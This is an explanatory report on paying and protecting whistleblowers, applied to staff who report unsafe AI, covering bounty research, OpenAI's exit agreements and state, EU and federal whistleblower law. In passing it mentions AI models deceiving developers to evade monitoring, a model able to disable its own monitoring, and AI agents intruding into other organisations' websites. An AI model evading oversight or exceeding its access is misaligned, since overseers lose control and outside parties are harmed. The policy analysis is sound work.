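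Dyck and colleagues also found that weak lawsuits were less common in health care than elsewhere, and concluded that rewards had not encouraged frivolous claims. But they counted shareholder suits, which whistleblowers do not file, so this is poor evidence about whether rewards attract baseless reports.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010) found no sign that legal protection alone brought more employees forward. Employees exposed 18% of the detected frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for whistleblowers at listed companies, and 13% afterward. One explanation the paper offers is that keeping a job is little comfort to someone whose colleagues shun her and whose career has stalled. However, auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, so employees' share could have fallen even if just as many of them had come forward.

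### Three court rulings that raised the rewards

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a stronger test, using 5,138 suits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. A federal appeals court binds only the trial courts in its own region, so its ruling can make suits more valuable there without affecting suits elsewhere.

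The researchers identified three such rulings. In 1994 an appeals court covering the western states limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in cases it had declined to join. A 2002 ruling in the Midwest allowed damages above the amount in the original complaint, and a later one allowed penalties far larger than the damages. The researchers compared courts in each region, before and after the ruling, with courts in regions where the rules had not changed.

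Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits where the rewards had risen. The number of suits did not fall elsewhere, so people were not just taking the same cases to friendlier courts. The Justice Department also investigated the average case for 36.5% longer, and the share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. If most of the additional suits had been baseless, the department would probably have dropped them quickly and a smaller share would have settled.

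Settlements are an imperfect measure of a case's merit here. The rulings that raised the whistleblower's reward also raised the amount a company could lose in court, so companies may have become more willing to settle weak cases. The department may also have worked harder because it had more to win. To check this, the researchers looked at fraud suits that the department had started without a whistleblower and found that these changed much less.

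An increase of 6.9% is modest, but it measures only the effect of raising an already large reward. AI safety staff would go from no reward to a possible one, which could have a larger effect, or a smaller one if the reward seemed remote.

Dey and colleagues found that the proportion of employees who had first complained internally was about the same before and after the rulings, which is evidence against employers' common objection that bounties tempt staff to bypass the company and go straight to the government. Of the 897 employees who did complain internally, most said that the company had ignored the problem, and only 6% said that it had opened an investigation. Companies fired 37% of the 897. These figures come from the whistleblowers' court filings, which give one side of a dispute and leave out complaints that companies dealt with properly, because those never led to a lawsuit.

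The researchers also found that, over the following decade, whistleblowers had annual incomes about $6,500 (8.6%) lower than colleagues of similar age in similar jobs. They compared this gap with an expected reward of about $140,000, calculated by multiplying the chance of a settlement (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and a whistleblower's typical share (20%).

Both figures can mislead. The researchers could not see anyone's salary, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. That measure may miss the lost income of a whistleblower who loses her job but doesn't move house. The expected reward is an average raised by a few very large settlements, and more than four in five suits produced no settlement. Whistleblowers who were paid waited four years on average. For Ruth, who earns $300,000, an expected $140,000 would be less than six months'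 pay.

### Penalties and deterrence

Insiders also seem to help regulators once a case is under way. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) examined US cases over misleading company accounts. The cases ran from 1978 to 2012 and involved 1,133 companies, 145 of which had at least one whistleblower complaint, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. Whistleblowers' help increased penalties by 30% and nearly doubled prison sentences, according to Compliance Week's *Whistleblowers Are Even More Costly Than You Thought*.

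The early draft also linked whistleblowers to cases that took ten months longer, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, the version published in 2018, reported that regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved.

This is good evidence that inside information is valuable, but it is little evidence about the effect of payment. For most of those years the SEC paid no sizeable bounties, so the whistleblowers came forward without one. The researchers allowed for differences such as the number and type of violations, but insiders may still have been more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway.

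Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, measured how spending changed after whistleblowers sued over four types of alleged fraud against Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The four types covered dozens of suits against hundreds of defendants. For each type, he compared spending on the suspect care with spending on similar care that the lawsuits had not affected, matching the two on their growth before the suits. He used the gap that opened after the suits began to estimate how much fraud they had prevented.

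The companies paid $1.9 billion in settlements. Medicare saved an estimated $18.9 billion in the five years after the suits were filed, net of any increase in spending on substitute treatments. Whistleblower suits also cost the federal government little to handle, less than $108.5 million in 2018.

The ratio of about ten to one would not hold for an ordinary suit, because these were among the largest successful cases. He also did not estimate what would have happened without a reward system. Government auditors might have caught some of the same fraud later. But he did not count any effect on other kinds of fraud, which would make the true savings larger.

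Berger and Lee tested whether the SEC's programme deterred wrongdoing at companies that nobody had accused of anything. The programme started in 2011 for every listed company at almost the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. But 17 states and the District of Columbia already had false claims laws covering financial fraud. A company whose shares were owned by one of these states' pension funds could already face a paid whistleblower, because defrauding its shareholders meant defrauding the state. Other companies first faced that risk in 2011.

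The estimated probability of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to those that had already faced the risk. This fall after 2011 cannot be credited to money alone, because the 2010 Act that created the SEC's programme also improved legal protection. But the earlier state laws, which had reduced the probability by 11.5%, had more effect where the rewards were stronger.

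Berger and Lee used the F-score, a formula that estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is that managers have manipulated them, rather than observing fraud itself. A company could therefore improve its score by hiding fraud better. Wiedman and Zhu (2018), in *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*, reached a similar conclusion using accruals, the accounting entries that separate reported profit from cash received. This measure is also drawn from company accounts. Neither result includes the cost of the programme to companies that had done nothing wrong.

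### Laboratory experiments and false reports

In a laboratory, researchers can see every offence, including those that nobody reports, and can change the reward while keeping everything else the same.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, set up small "firms" of three people and a "public" of six. A manager could break the rules to earn money for the firm, including its employees, at the public's expense. An employee could then report the manager, who would automatically pay a penalty. Reporting cost the employee money overall in some versions of the game, while in others a reward left her better off. The researchers also varied whether members of the public could send her a smiling or frowning face, and whether they knew how much the manager's conduct had cost them.

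In a game run by Butler and colleagues, rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken players' desire for public approval. The prospect of public judgement encouraged reporting when the public knew about the harm and discouraged it otherwise. The sums and stakes were small, and players did not risk their careers.

Butler and colleagues also review experiments on other offences. In Bigoni and co-authors' experiment on price-fixing, rewarding the first firm to report led to frequent reporting and strongly deterred cartels. In Abbink and Wu's experiment on bribery, rewards and amnesty strongly deterred bribes between strangers but had a limited effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. An AI safety team is closer to the group with repeated dealings, since its members work together for years and may later apply to one another's companies.

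Most of these games are a poor guide to false reports. In the first, for instance, a report brought an automatic penalty, and nobody had to decide whether it was true. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) included that decision by having one player act as prosecutor. The experiment tested legal protection and involved no bounty. When employees could get protection easily, they made more reports, both truthful and false. The false ones made prosecutors less inclined to investigate, which weakened deterrence. A later version, *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), concluded that false claims only partly explained why detection and deterrence had not improved as predicted.

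Protection and bounties attract false reports for different reasons. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work can benefit from protection as soon as she files a report, even a baseless one. A bounty pays her nothing until a regulator has established a breach. This should discourage people from inventing offences, but it does not stop them from sending in weak tips in the hope of an award, as the SEC's two mass filers show. A new AI regulator would probably have fewer staff to read those tips than the SEC has.

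Reporting could also harm working relationships. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) describes an experiment in which a manager could embezzle money from a third party, and an employee who saw this could trigger an investigation. The two then played a game in which they had to trust each other to do well. The results suggest that protecting whistleblowers could deter embezzlement but also damage cooperation between managers and employees. Safety work would suffer from a loss of trust because it depends on engineers telling managers about problems early. The experiment did not test whether paying whistleblowers makes the damage worse.

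### Does money weaken moral motives?

Payment can replace a person's wish to do the right thing, an effect psychologists call crowding out. Someone who would have reported a danger out of conscience may hesitate if reporting looks like a way to get rich, or may decide that a problem isn't worth reporting if it's too small to earn a reward.

Interviews with whistleblowers give this objection some support. Kesselheim and co-authors spoke to a small sample of people who had brought qui tam suits against pharmaceutical companies, and these relators said the reward had not motivated them. According to the summary by Dey and colleagues, nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company, and only a few had set out to file a lawsuit. Most went to court because of how the company responded.

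These answers are hard to take at face value, since few people would tell a researcher that they did it for the money. The researchers acknowledged this bias, and also that memories may have shifted over time, according to a MedPage Today report on the study (Bankhead, 2010). Their sample included only suits that the Justice Department had joined and that had recovered money. Even if every answer was honest, the reward may have mattered because a relator needs a lawyer, and lawyers who take such cases for a share of the proceeds would be much harder to find if there were no proceeds.

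The most direct evidence for crowding out comes from an experiment by Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*. They found that in certain contexts a reward programme led to less reporting than no reward. Their result does not mean that rewards usually backfire.

Conditions attached to a reward may cause similar trouble. Scheetz and Wall asked office workers and managers how they would respond to frauds above and below the size that could earn an SEC award. People who knew about the rewards appeared more inclined to delay reporting. In follow-up interviews, some were confused about whether the $1 million threshold applied to the fraud or to the penalty. Someone who wrongly thinks it applies to the fraud has a reason to wait until the fraud grows. If someone waits to report a dangerous AI model, the company could release it during the delay. The SEC cuts awards for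 delay, which partly addresses the problem, but only for people who know the rule. Both experiments dealt with imagined situations, in which people could say they would report without facing any consequences.

Giving the reward money to someone else may encourage reporting. Kelly, Lennard and Tian studied internal company programmes and compared cash with these "prosocial" rewards, which benefit the whistleblower less than cash does. Prosocial rewards made people more likely to report than no reward did, and motivated them no less than cash. The researchers found weak evidence that the rewards worked by making whistleblowing seem more moral.

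The field studies cannot fully settle this dispute. Dey and colleagues compared larger rewards with smaller ones, so they could not detect people who were put off by the existence of any reward. The health-care comparison by Dyck and colleagues comes closer because it compares industries with rewards to industries largely without them, and it suggests that rewards increase reporting. Crowding out probably affects some people, but in American fraud cases rewards appear to bring forward more people than they put off.

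The balance could be different for AI safety staff, because many of them chose the work out of concern about the technology. A legislature can limit the damage by making the bounty optional, so that people who dislike the idea can report without claiming it. An employer could still suggest that they reported for the money.

### The British objections

British financial regulators have made the most prominent case against rewards. In 2014 Parliament asked the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority for their views. They replied jointly that there was no empirical evidence that incentives increased the number or quality of disclosures. They also warned that rewards would benefit only a few people, could encourage malicious reports or entrapment, and might undermine companies' internal reporting systems.

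Butler and colleagues call the regulators' claim about evidence incorrect. The comparison between health care and other industries was published in 2009, five years before the regulators made that claim. Later research also weakens the objection that rewards discourage internal reporting, at least for qui tam suits, because larger rewards did not reduce the proportion of employees who complained to their company first.

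The SEC's figures confirm the regulators' point that few whistleblowers are paid. This is a serious objection if bounties are meant to compensate everyone who suffers for reporting. It matters less if they are meant to deter companies, because managers do not know which employees will be paid. The warning about entrapment is harder to dismiss. An employee could encourage a colleague's misconduct, or let it grow, to report a bigger offence. None of the studies above measured how often this happens.

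The European Union took a similar position to the British regulators. Its 2019 whistleblower directive does not require member states to offer rewards, as Dey and colleagues note.

Britain has since moved towards rewards, though outside the two regulators' field. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices cartels, raised its maximum payment to informants from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, introduced a scheme similar to the American model, which offers 15% to 30% of the extra tax collected when a tip leads to the recovery of at least £1.5 million. Neither scheme pays for reports of physical danger.

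### From fraud to safety

The closest evidence on safety comes from medical fraud, because some of it involves treatment that patients did not need. Leder-Luis studied four types of fraud, one of which involved kyphoplasty, an operation on fractured bones in the spine. In an earlier version of his paper, he reported that the changes in care after the lawsuits modestly improved patients' health. In the 2023 version, he reported only that he found no evidence that whistleblowing had harmed patients. He also cites Howard and McCarthy, who found that enforcement under the False Claims Act deterred the overuse of implanted heart devices. Paying for reports of fraud can therefore change how doctors treat people. But the offence in these cases was still a false bill, which gave investigators something to check and a sum to recover.

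In the model that Leder-Luis uses, a whistleblower weighs the cost of a lawsuit against her chance of winning and the amount the government would recover. A safety report may offer neither a chance of winning nor any money to recover. Suppose Ruth sees a 30% chance that a regulator will fine her employer $10 million for skipping a safety test, and the award share is 20%. Her expected bounty is $600,000, which might well persuade her to report. If skipping the test broke no law, her expected bounty falls close to zero, however dangerous the AI model is.

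A whistleblower receives a share of what the government recovers for past fraud, but nothing for the fraud that her suit prevents. In the Medicare cases, the prevented fraud was worth about ten times as much as the settlements. The gap could be far wider with AI, because safety reports are meant to prevent harm. A percentage of a fine would then be a poor guide to how much a report was worth.

Safety reports are also harder to verify. An investigator can compare a bill with a patient's record, and a court can decide whether they match. If an engineer says a model is too dangerous to release, other competent engineers may disagree, and there may be no accident to prove either side right. Even among fraud suits, fewer than 30% of those that Dey and colleagues studied in detail ended in a settlement. Reports about predicted dangers would probably fail more often, and the protection experiment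 suggests investigators lose interest when too many reports are unreliable. Ruth's report is easier to check than a general warning because it concerns whether the company ran the test.

Public attitudes may also discourage safety whistleblowers. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, people reported less when they were judged by a public that did not know about the harm. An engineer who reports a danger that has not yet hurt anyone is in that position. Confidentiality would help her, as it helps whistleblowers in the SEC's programme. Money might help too, since public judgement did not substantially weaken the effect of rewards in the experiment.

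Rewards also need credible penalties to work. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire (2023)* describes a laboratory test of companies' internal reporting systems. The systems deterred misconduct when punishment was severe and certain, but could make matters worse when it was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. The fraud studies come from the United States, where companies that lose under the False Claims Act pay triple damages. An AI law with fines as low as South Korea's would be unlikely to produce similar results, whatever share the whistleblower received.

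Vehicle safety should eventually provide a better test, but NHTSA's programme is still too young to provide one. The agency had not yet paid anyone when Kim Gwang-ho reported Hyundai's engines, so it is doubtful that the prospect of money influenced him much. Engineers have had both a past award and final rules to rely on only since the end of 2024.

Aviation regulators learn about many safety problems without paying for reports. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of errors and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. The system has received well over a million reports. NASA removes the names before it shares them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not fine or suspend people for accidental violations that they report within ten days.

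A similar system could work for many AI problems, such as when a tester runs an evaluation incorrectly or an operator gives an agent too much access by mistake. Those people mainly want to avoid punishment, and immunity gives them that. Immunity offers much less to an engineer who has made no error but whose managers have hidden a test result. She needs protection from her employer and perhaps a reason to risk her career, and immunity from the regulator provides neither.

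## What protection do people who report unsafe AI have now?

An engineer who reports that her managers hid a test result has to rely on anti-retaliation law. In the United States, how well that law protects her depends on where she works, what her job is and whether the danger she reports involves a broken rule. Lawmakers began to take a particular interest in AI staff in 2024, after people leaving OpenAI objected to agreements the company asked them to sign.

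### The OpenAI exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earn, or "vest", over several years. Until May 2024, it asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. The agreement also forbade signers to reveal that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or was keeping a promise.

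Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned that spring after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly, and he refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI backed down and released most former staff from the promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that was true, the threat could keep people quiet, because departing employees had no way of knowing it.

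In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

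The next month, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had required staff to give up any right to a whistleblower award and to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Such terms would break Rule 21F-17, the SEC's ban on impeding whistleblowers.

OpenAI replied that its policy already protected the right to make lawful disclosures, and that it had removed the ban on criticism from its departure papers. It later published its policy on raising concerns. These changes were voluntary and applied only to OpenAI. The complaint also reached Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act ten months later.

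### State and European law

California was the first state to write whistleblower rules specifically for frontier developers. Employees elsewhere in the United States mostly depend on general state law, while the European Union has extended its existing whistleblower rules to AI.

| Law and date in force | Who is covered | What they may report, and to whom | Remedy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
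| California's SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Staff of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53; to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act | A lawsuit, with legal fees; a court can order temporary relief while the case runs | None |
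| New York's RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | Nobody, as the Act has no whistleblower protection | Any member of the public may report a critical safety incident to a new state office | None | None |
| New York's general whistleblower statute (present form since January 2022) | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; to a supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay and legal fees, and in the worst cases punitive damages | None |
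| Illinois's general Whistleblower Act (present form since January 2025) | Employees | A breach of state or federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety; to a supervisor or a government agency | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal fees and limited further damages | None |
| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive (2 August 2026 for reports about the AI Act) | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act; inside the company, to a public authority or, under certain conditions, in public | Full compensation under national law; the employer must prove that it had another reason for its action | None |

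Ruth's report falls within California's SB 53. She tests models for safety, so she is probably one of the staff the law covers, and a false account of a test breaches it. A product engineer at the same company who happens to discover a model's ability to work with pathogens is less clearly protected. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, explain that any employee may report a breach of the law, but only those responsible for critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic risk that breaches nothing. They call that group ambiguously defined, so the product engineer would have to guess whether a court would include her.

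They also object that SB 53 leaves too much to individuals. A developer must publish an assessment of catastrophic risk for each model, but it does not have to give the specifics of a risk, update the assessment when it discovers a new risk, or act on a likely harm before it happens. An employee who sees the danger growing may then be the only person in a position to tell the state. SB 53 does require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which could catch some of these problems earlier.

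New York came close to stronger rules than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. That version protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, copied much of SB 53 but dropped the whistleblower section, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also removed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given employees a clear breach to report.

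Only a public reporting channel remains. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from developers and members of the public. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A critical safety incident also generally means that something has already gone wrong, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model, so an engineer who expects a disaster would usually have no incident to report. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

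New York's general whistleblower statute gives her more protection. The RAISE Act leaves rights under other laws intact, and the general statute covers reports of danger as well as lawbreaking. An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger to public health or safety. Illinois recently enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, but an engineer there does not have to fit her report to its definitions, because the state's general Whistleblower Act also covers dangers.

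The European rules protect the widest group of people. A contractor's technician, a job applicant who learns something during recruitment and a shareholder can all qualify. The Directive also protects a whistleblower who goes to the press, if she first reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, or if she has good reason to believe that the public faces an imminent danger. Its scope depends on the AI Act's rules, though, so it may not cover a danger that the Act does not regulate. The Act treats systems that rank emergency patients as high-risk, so the nurses with the faulty triage software could use the Directive in Europe once the duties on such systems apply.

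### The federal bill

No federal statute in the United States specifically protects private-sector staff who report unsafe AI. A US Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), would add this protection for reports of two kinds of problem.

The bill defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. An engineer who reports that outsiders could copy a model's weights would be covered, even if the poor security broke no law. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A worker needs only to reasonably believe that she is reporting one of these.

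The bill covers almost any business that pays an employee or independent contractor. It defines AI broadly, excluding only common products with AI built in, such as word processors. It would therefore protect the hospital's nurses as well as Ruth. The hospital's managers kept the triage software running after a review confirmed its fault, which looks like a failure to respond to a specific danger to health.

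Under the bill, workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employer retaliated, the worker would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She would have to show that her report contributed to the employer's action. The bill borrows its procedures from an aviation whistleblower law, under which the employer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

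A worker who won her case would get her job back with her seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Ruth, out of work for a year, would receive $600,000 in back pay. The bill offers no award for the report itself.

The bill gives a worker up to six years to sue, or three years from when she learned the facts if that comes later, with a maximum of ten. But she must first complain to the Labor Department. The aviation law allows 90 days for that complaint, and the bill sets no other deadline. A worker who relies on the six-year limit could therefore lose her claim after 90 days.

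### Lawbreaking and "substantial and specific" danger

The bill's second definition matters because most protection for private-sector workers covers only particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. Under a danger standard, the employee would have had to show only a reasonable belief that the risk was serious and concrete.

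Congress has used this standard for federal employees for decades, and courts applying it look at how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how severe it would be. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told a newspaper in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and parkways less safe. The shortages broke no law. The government fired her, and she won her job back in 2011 after her case went to a federal appeals court twice. Her case shows that the standard can protect a warning about a lawful decision, though she waited about seven years for that protection.

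A researcher who warns that advanced AI may one day escape human control would probably fail this test, because the harm is distant and she cannot say how likely it is. A researcher with logs showing that a model due for release in two weeks gives working instructions for a dangerous pathogen would have a much better claim. The standard leaves out reasonable but general fears, which include many of the concerns that AI safety staff discuss among themselves.

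California's SB 53 also refers to a specific and substantial danger, but its threshold is much higher. The danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An AI agent that could cripple one hospital's computers might endanger 20 patients, so a report about it could meet the federal bill's standard but not California's.

Some supporters of the federal bill criticise its definition of an AI violation as a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, say that no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement. A whistleblower would have to deal with both the danger and the employer's response, and an employer could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase.

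The reasonable-belief rule reduces this problem, since a whistleblower could be wrong about whether the response was adequate and still be protected. The wording would most hurt someone who reports quickly. Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday that a model can disable its own monitoring, and tells a regulator on Tuesday because the release is on Wednesday. The company has had no time to respond, so its lawyers could argue that she had no violation to report.

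### The bill's progress to December 2026

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties, and House members introduced a matching bill, H.R. 3460. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, since Congress passes a defence bill every year. They say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered independent contractors.

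A second route opened on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included its own whistleblower protections. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would also have blocked for three years state laws on how developers build AI models, and Trahan's office said it would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. SB 53 is one of those laws, so some staff in California could lose whistleblower rights they already have if Congress displaced it without an equally strong replacement.

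Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into separate bills, and the safety rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a measure without a vote if no senator objects. The bill did not pass, and Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November.

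The elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. On 1 December, Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, and public debate over additions to it was mostly about exports of AI chips to China. It was not yet clear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so if the amendment fails, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal. Having sponsors in both parties should make that easier.

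### People whom the laws leave exposed

Some of the people best placed to spot a dangerous model do not work for its developer. Developers ask independent organisations to test models before release, often through unpaid partnerships. A researcher at one of these organisations might see that the developer published only the favourable results. The federal bill would protect her if her employer, the testing organisation, punished her for reporting this. But Gitau and colleagues point out that she would have no claim against the developer, because it does not pay her and so is not her employer. The developer could cut off her access to its models or exclude her organisation from future tests.

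SB 53 has a similar gap. According to Ganz and Koch, legislators removed protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, and developers can use confidentiality agreements to stop evaluators from reporting concerns to a regulator. This gives evaluators a strong reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected whistleblowers at listed companies, but the Labor Department read it so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that the Act also covered contractors' employees. To avoid similar gaps for AI, Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would help invited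 testers, but independent researchers who probe a public chatbot without an agreement would still risk losing their accounts or being sued.

Most frontier developers have been private companies, so employees could not simply sell their shares on a stock exchange. They usually had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy employees' shares and decides who may take part. An employer can therefore hurt a whistleblower by leaving her out of the next sale, without cutting her salary or taking away her shares.

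The federal bill doubles "back pay" without saying whether this includes equity. An engineer might earn $557,000 a year, the self-reported median at Anthropic, with roughly half of it in equity. If she lost a year's work and a court counted both salary and equity, she would receive about $1.1 million. If it counted only salary, she would receive about $560,000, which would only replace what she lost. Courts have often treated the value of equity as speculative, and a California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. The bill's general compensation clause might still cover the difference, but a whistleblower would have to risk her savings on that. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state that taking back equity is retaliation, which would have covered the threat to Kokotajlo.

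Many foreign staff work on H-1B or similar visas that depend on their employer. A worker who loses such a job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under the federal bill, she could go to court only after the Labor Department had gone 180 days without a final decision. By then she might be living abroad, and double back pay would come too late to keep her in the country. Gitau and colleagues propose that the government let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending, if she makes a credible showing that retaliation put her status at risk. She would get this help before winning her case, as she would under the POWER Act, an immigration bill they take as a model.

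The bill also doesn't address reports that are part of someone's job. If a safety tester writes up dangerous results every week, her employer could argue that those reports are ordinary work, not whistleblowing. Federal employees lost cases on this ground until Congress changed their law in 2012. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports even if they are part of the employee's duties. The federal bill's wording on internal reports resembles that of Sarbanes-Oxley, under which a Labor Department review board has protected reports made as part of the job. AI staff would therefore have a good argument that they are protected too, but an explicit provision in the bill would spare them from having to make it.

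Even a worker the law clearly covers has to show why her employer acted. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Gitau and colleagues suggest presuming retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. California already has a similar presumption for many reports of lawbreaking. Such a presumption would not settle a disputed case, but it would make the company produce its evidence first.

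They would also protect some disclosures to the public, on conditions close to Europe's. They describe this as unprecedented in the United States. That is true for most private-sector workers, but federal employees already have some protection for speaking to the press, as Chambers did. Developers would object that a public warning about a model's weakness could help attackers exploit it. A whistleblower can reduce this risk by describing the danger without the technical details, though a company can more easily dismiss a vague warning.

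### Two governments ask for tips

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, launched an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer the office's questions through a secure inbox. The Directive's protection for reports about the AI Act began only on 2 August 2026, so for about eight months people could use the tool without being sure that the law would protect them from their employers.

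Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if no expert American office exists. They cite a survey by Koch's whistleblower charity, in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand a concern and act on it. The unanimous result is striking, even though people who answer such a survey are probably more worried than their colleagues.

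An engineer in San Francisco who reported unsafe AI to a European regulator in Brussels would be taking a legal risk. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a European regulator. The federal bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying whether a foreign one counts. She could report anonymously, but in a small team her employer might identify her by guessing who had seen the evidence.

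On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers who know of dangerous or illegal conduct in AI development to report it through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. The alert named no company and applied to any worker with inside knowledge, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

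James asked for these tips more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, so for now she has to rely on other laws. An analysis on Mondaq lists the state's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. The hacking law could be useful in cases like the attack on Hugging Face. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few states have sued or are considering lawsuits over AI agents that intruded into other organisations' websites, though they have generally relied on consumer protection law.

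On 17 November James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. It was still hiring lawyers at the end of the month. Investigating a tip about a missing safety test requires someone who can read the test records, so the unit's value to whistleblowers will depend partly on whether it also hires technical staff.

James's alert offered no money. New York pays whistleblowers a share of what it recovers under its False Claims Act, but that law covers fraud against the state and local governments. The general whistleblower statute would protect a worker who answered the alert with evidence that a model endangered the public, but the worker would have no prospect of a reward.

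## Which bounty schemes have been proposed for AI?

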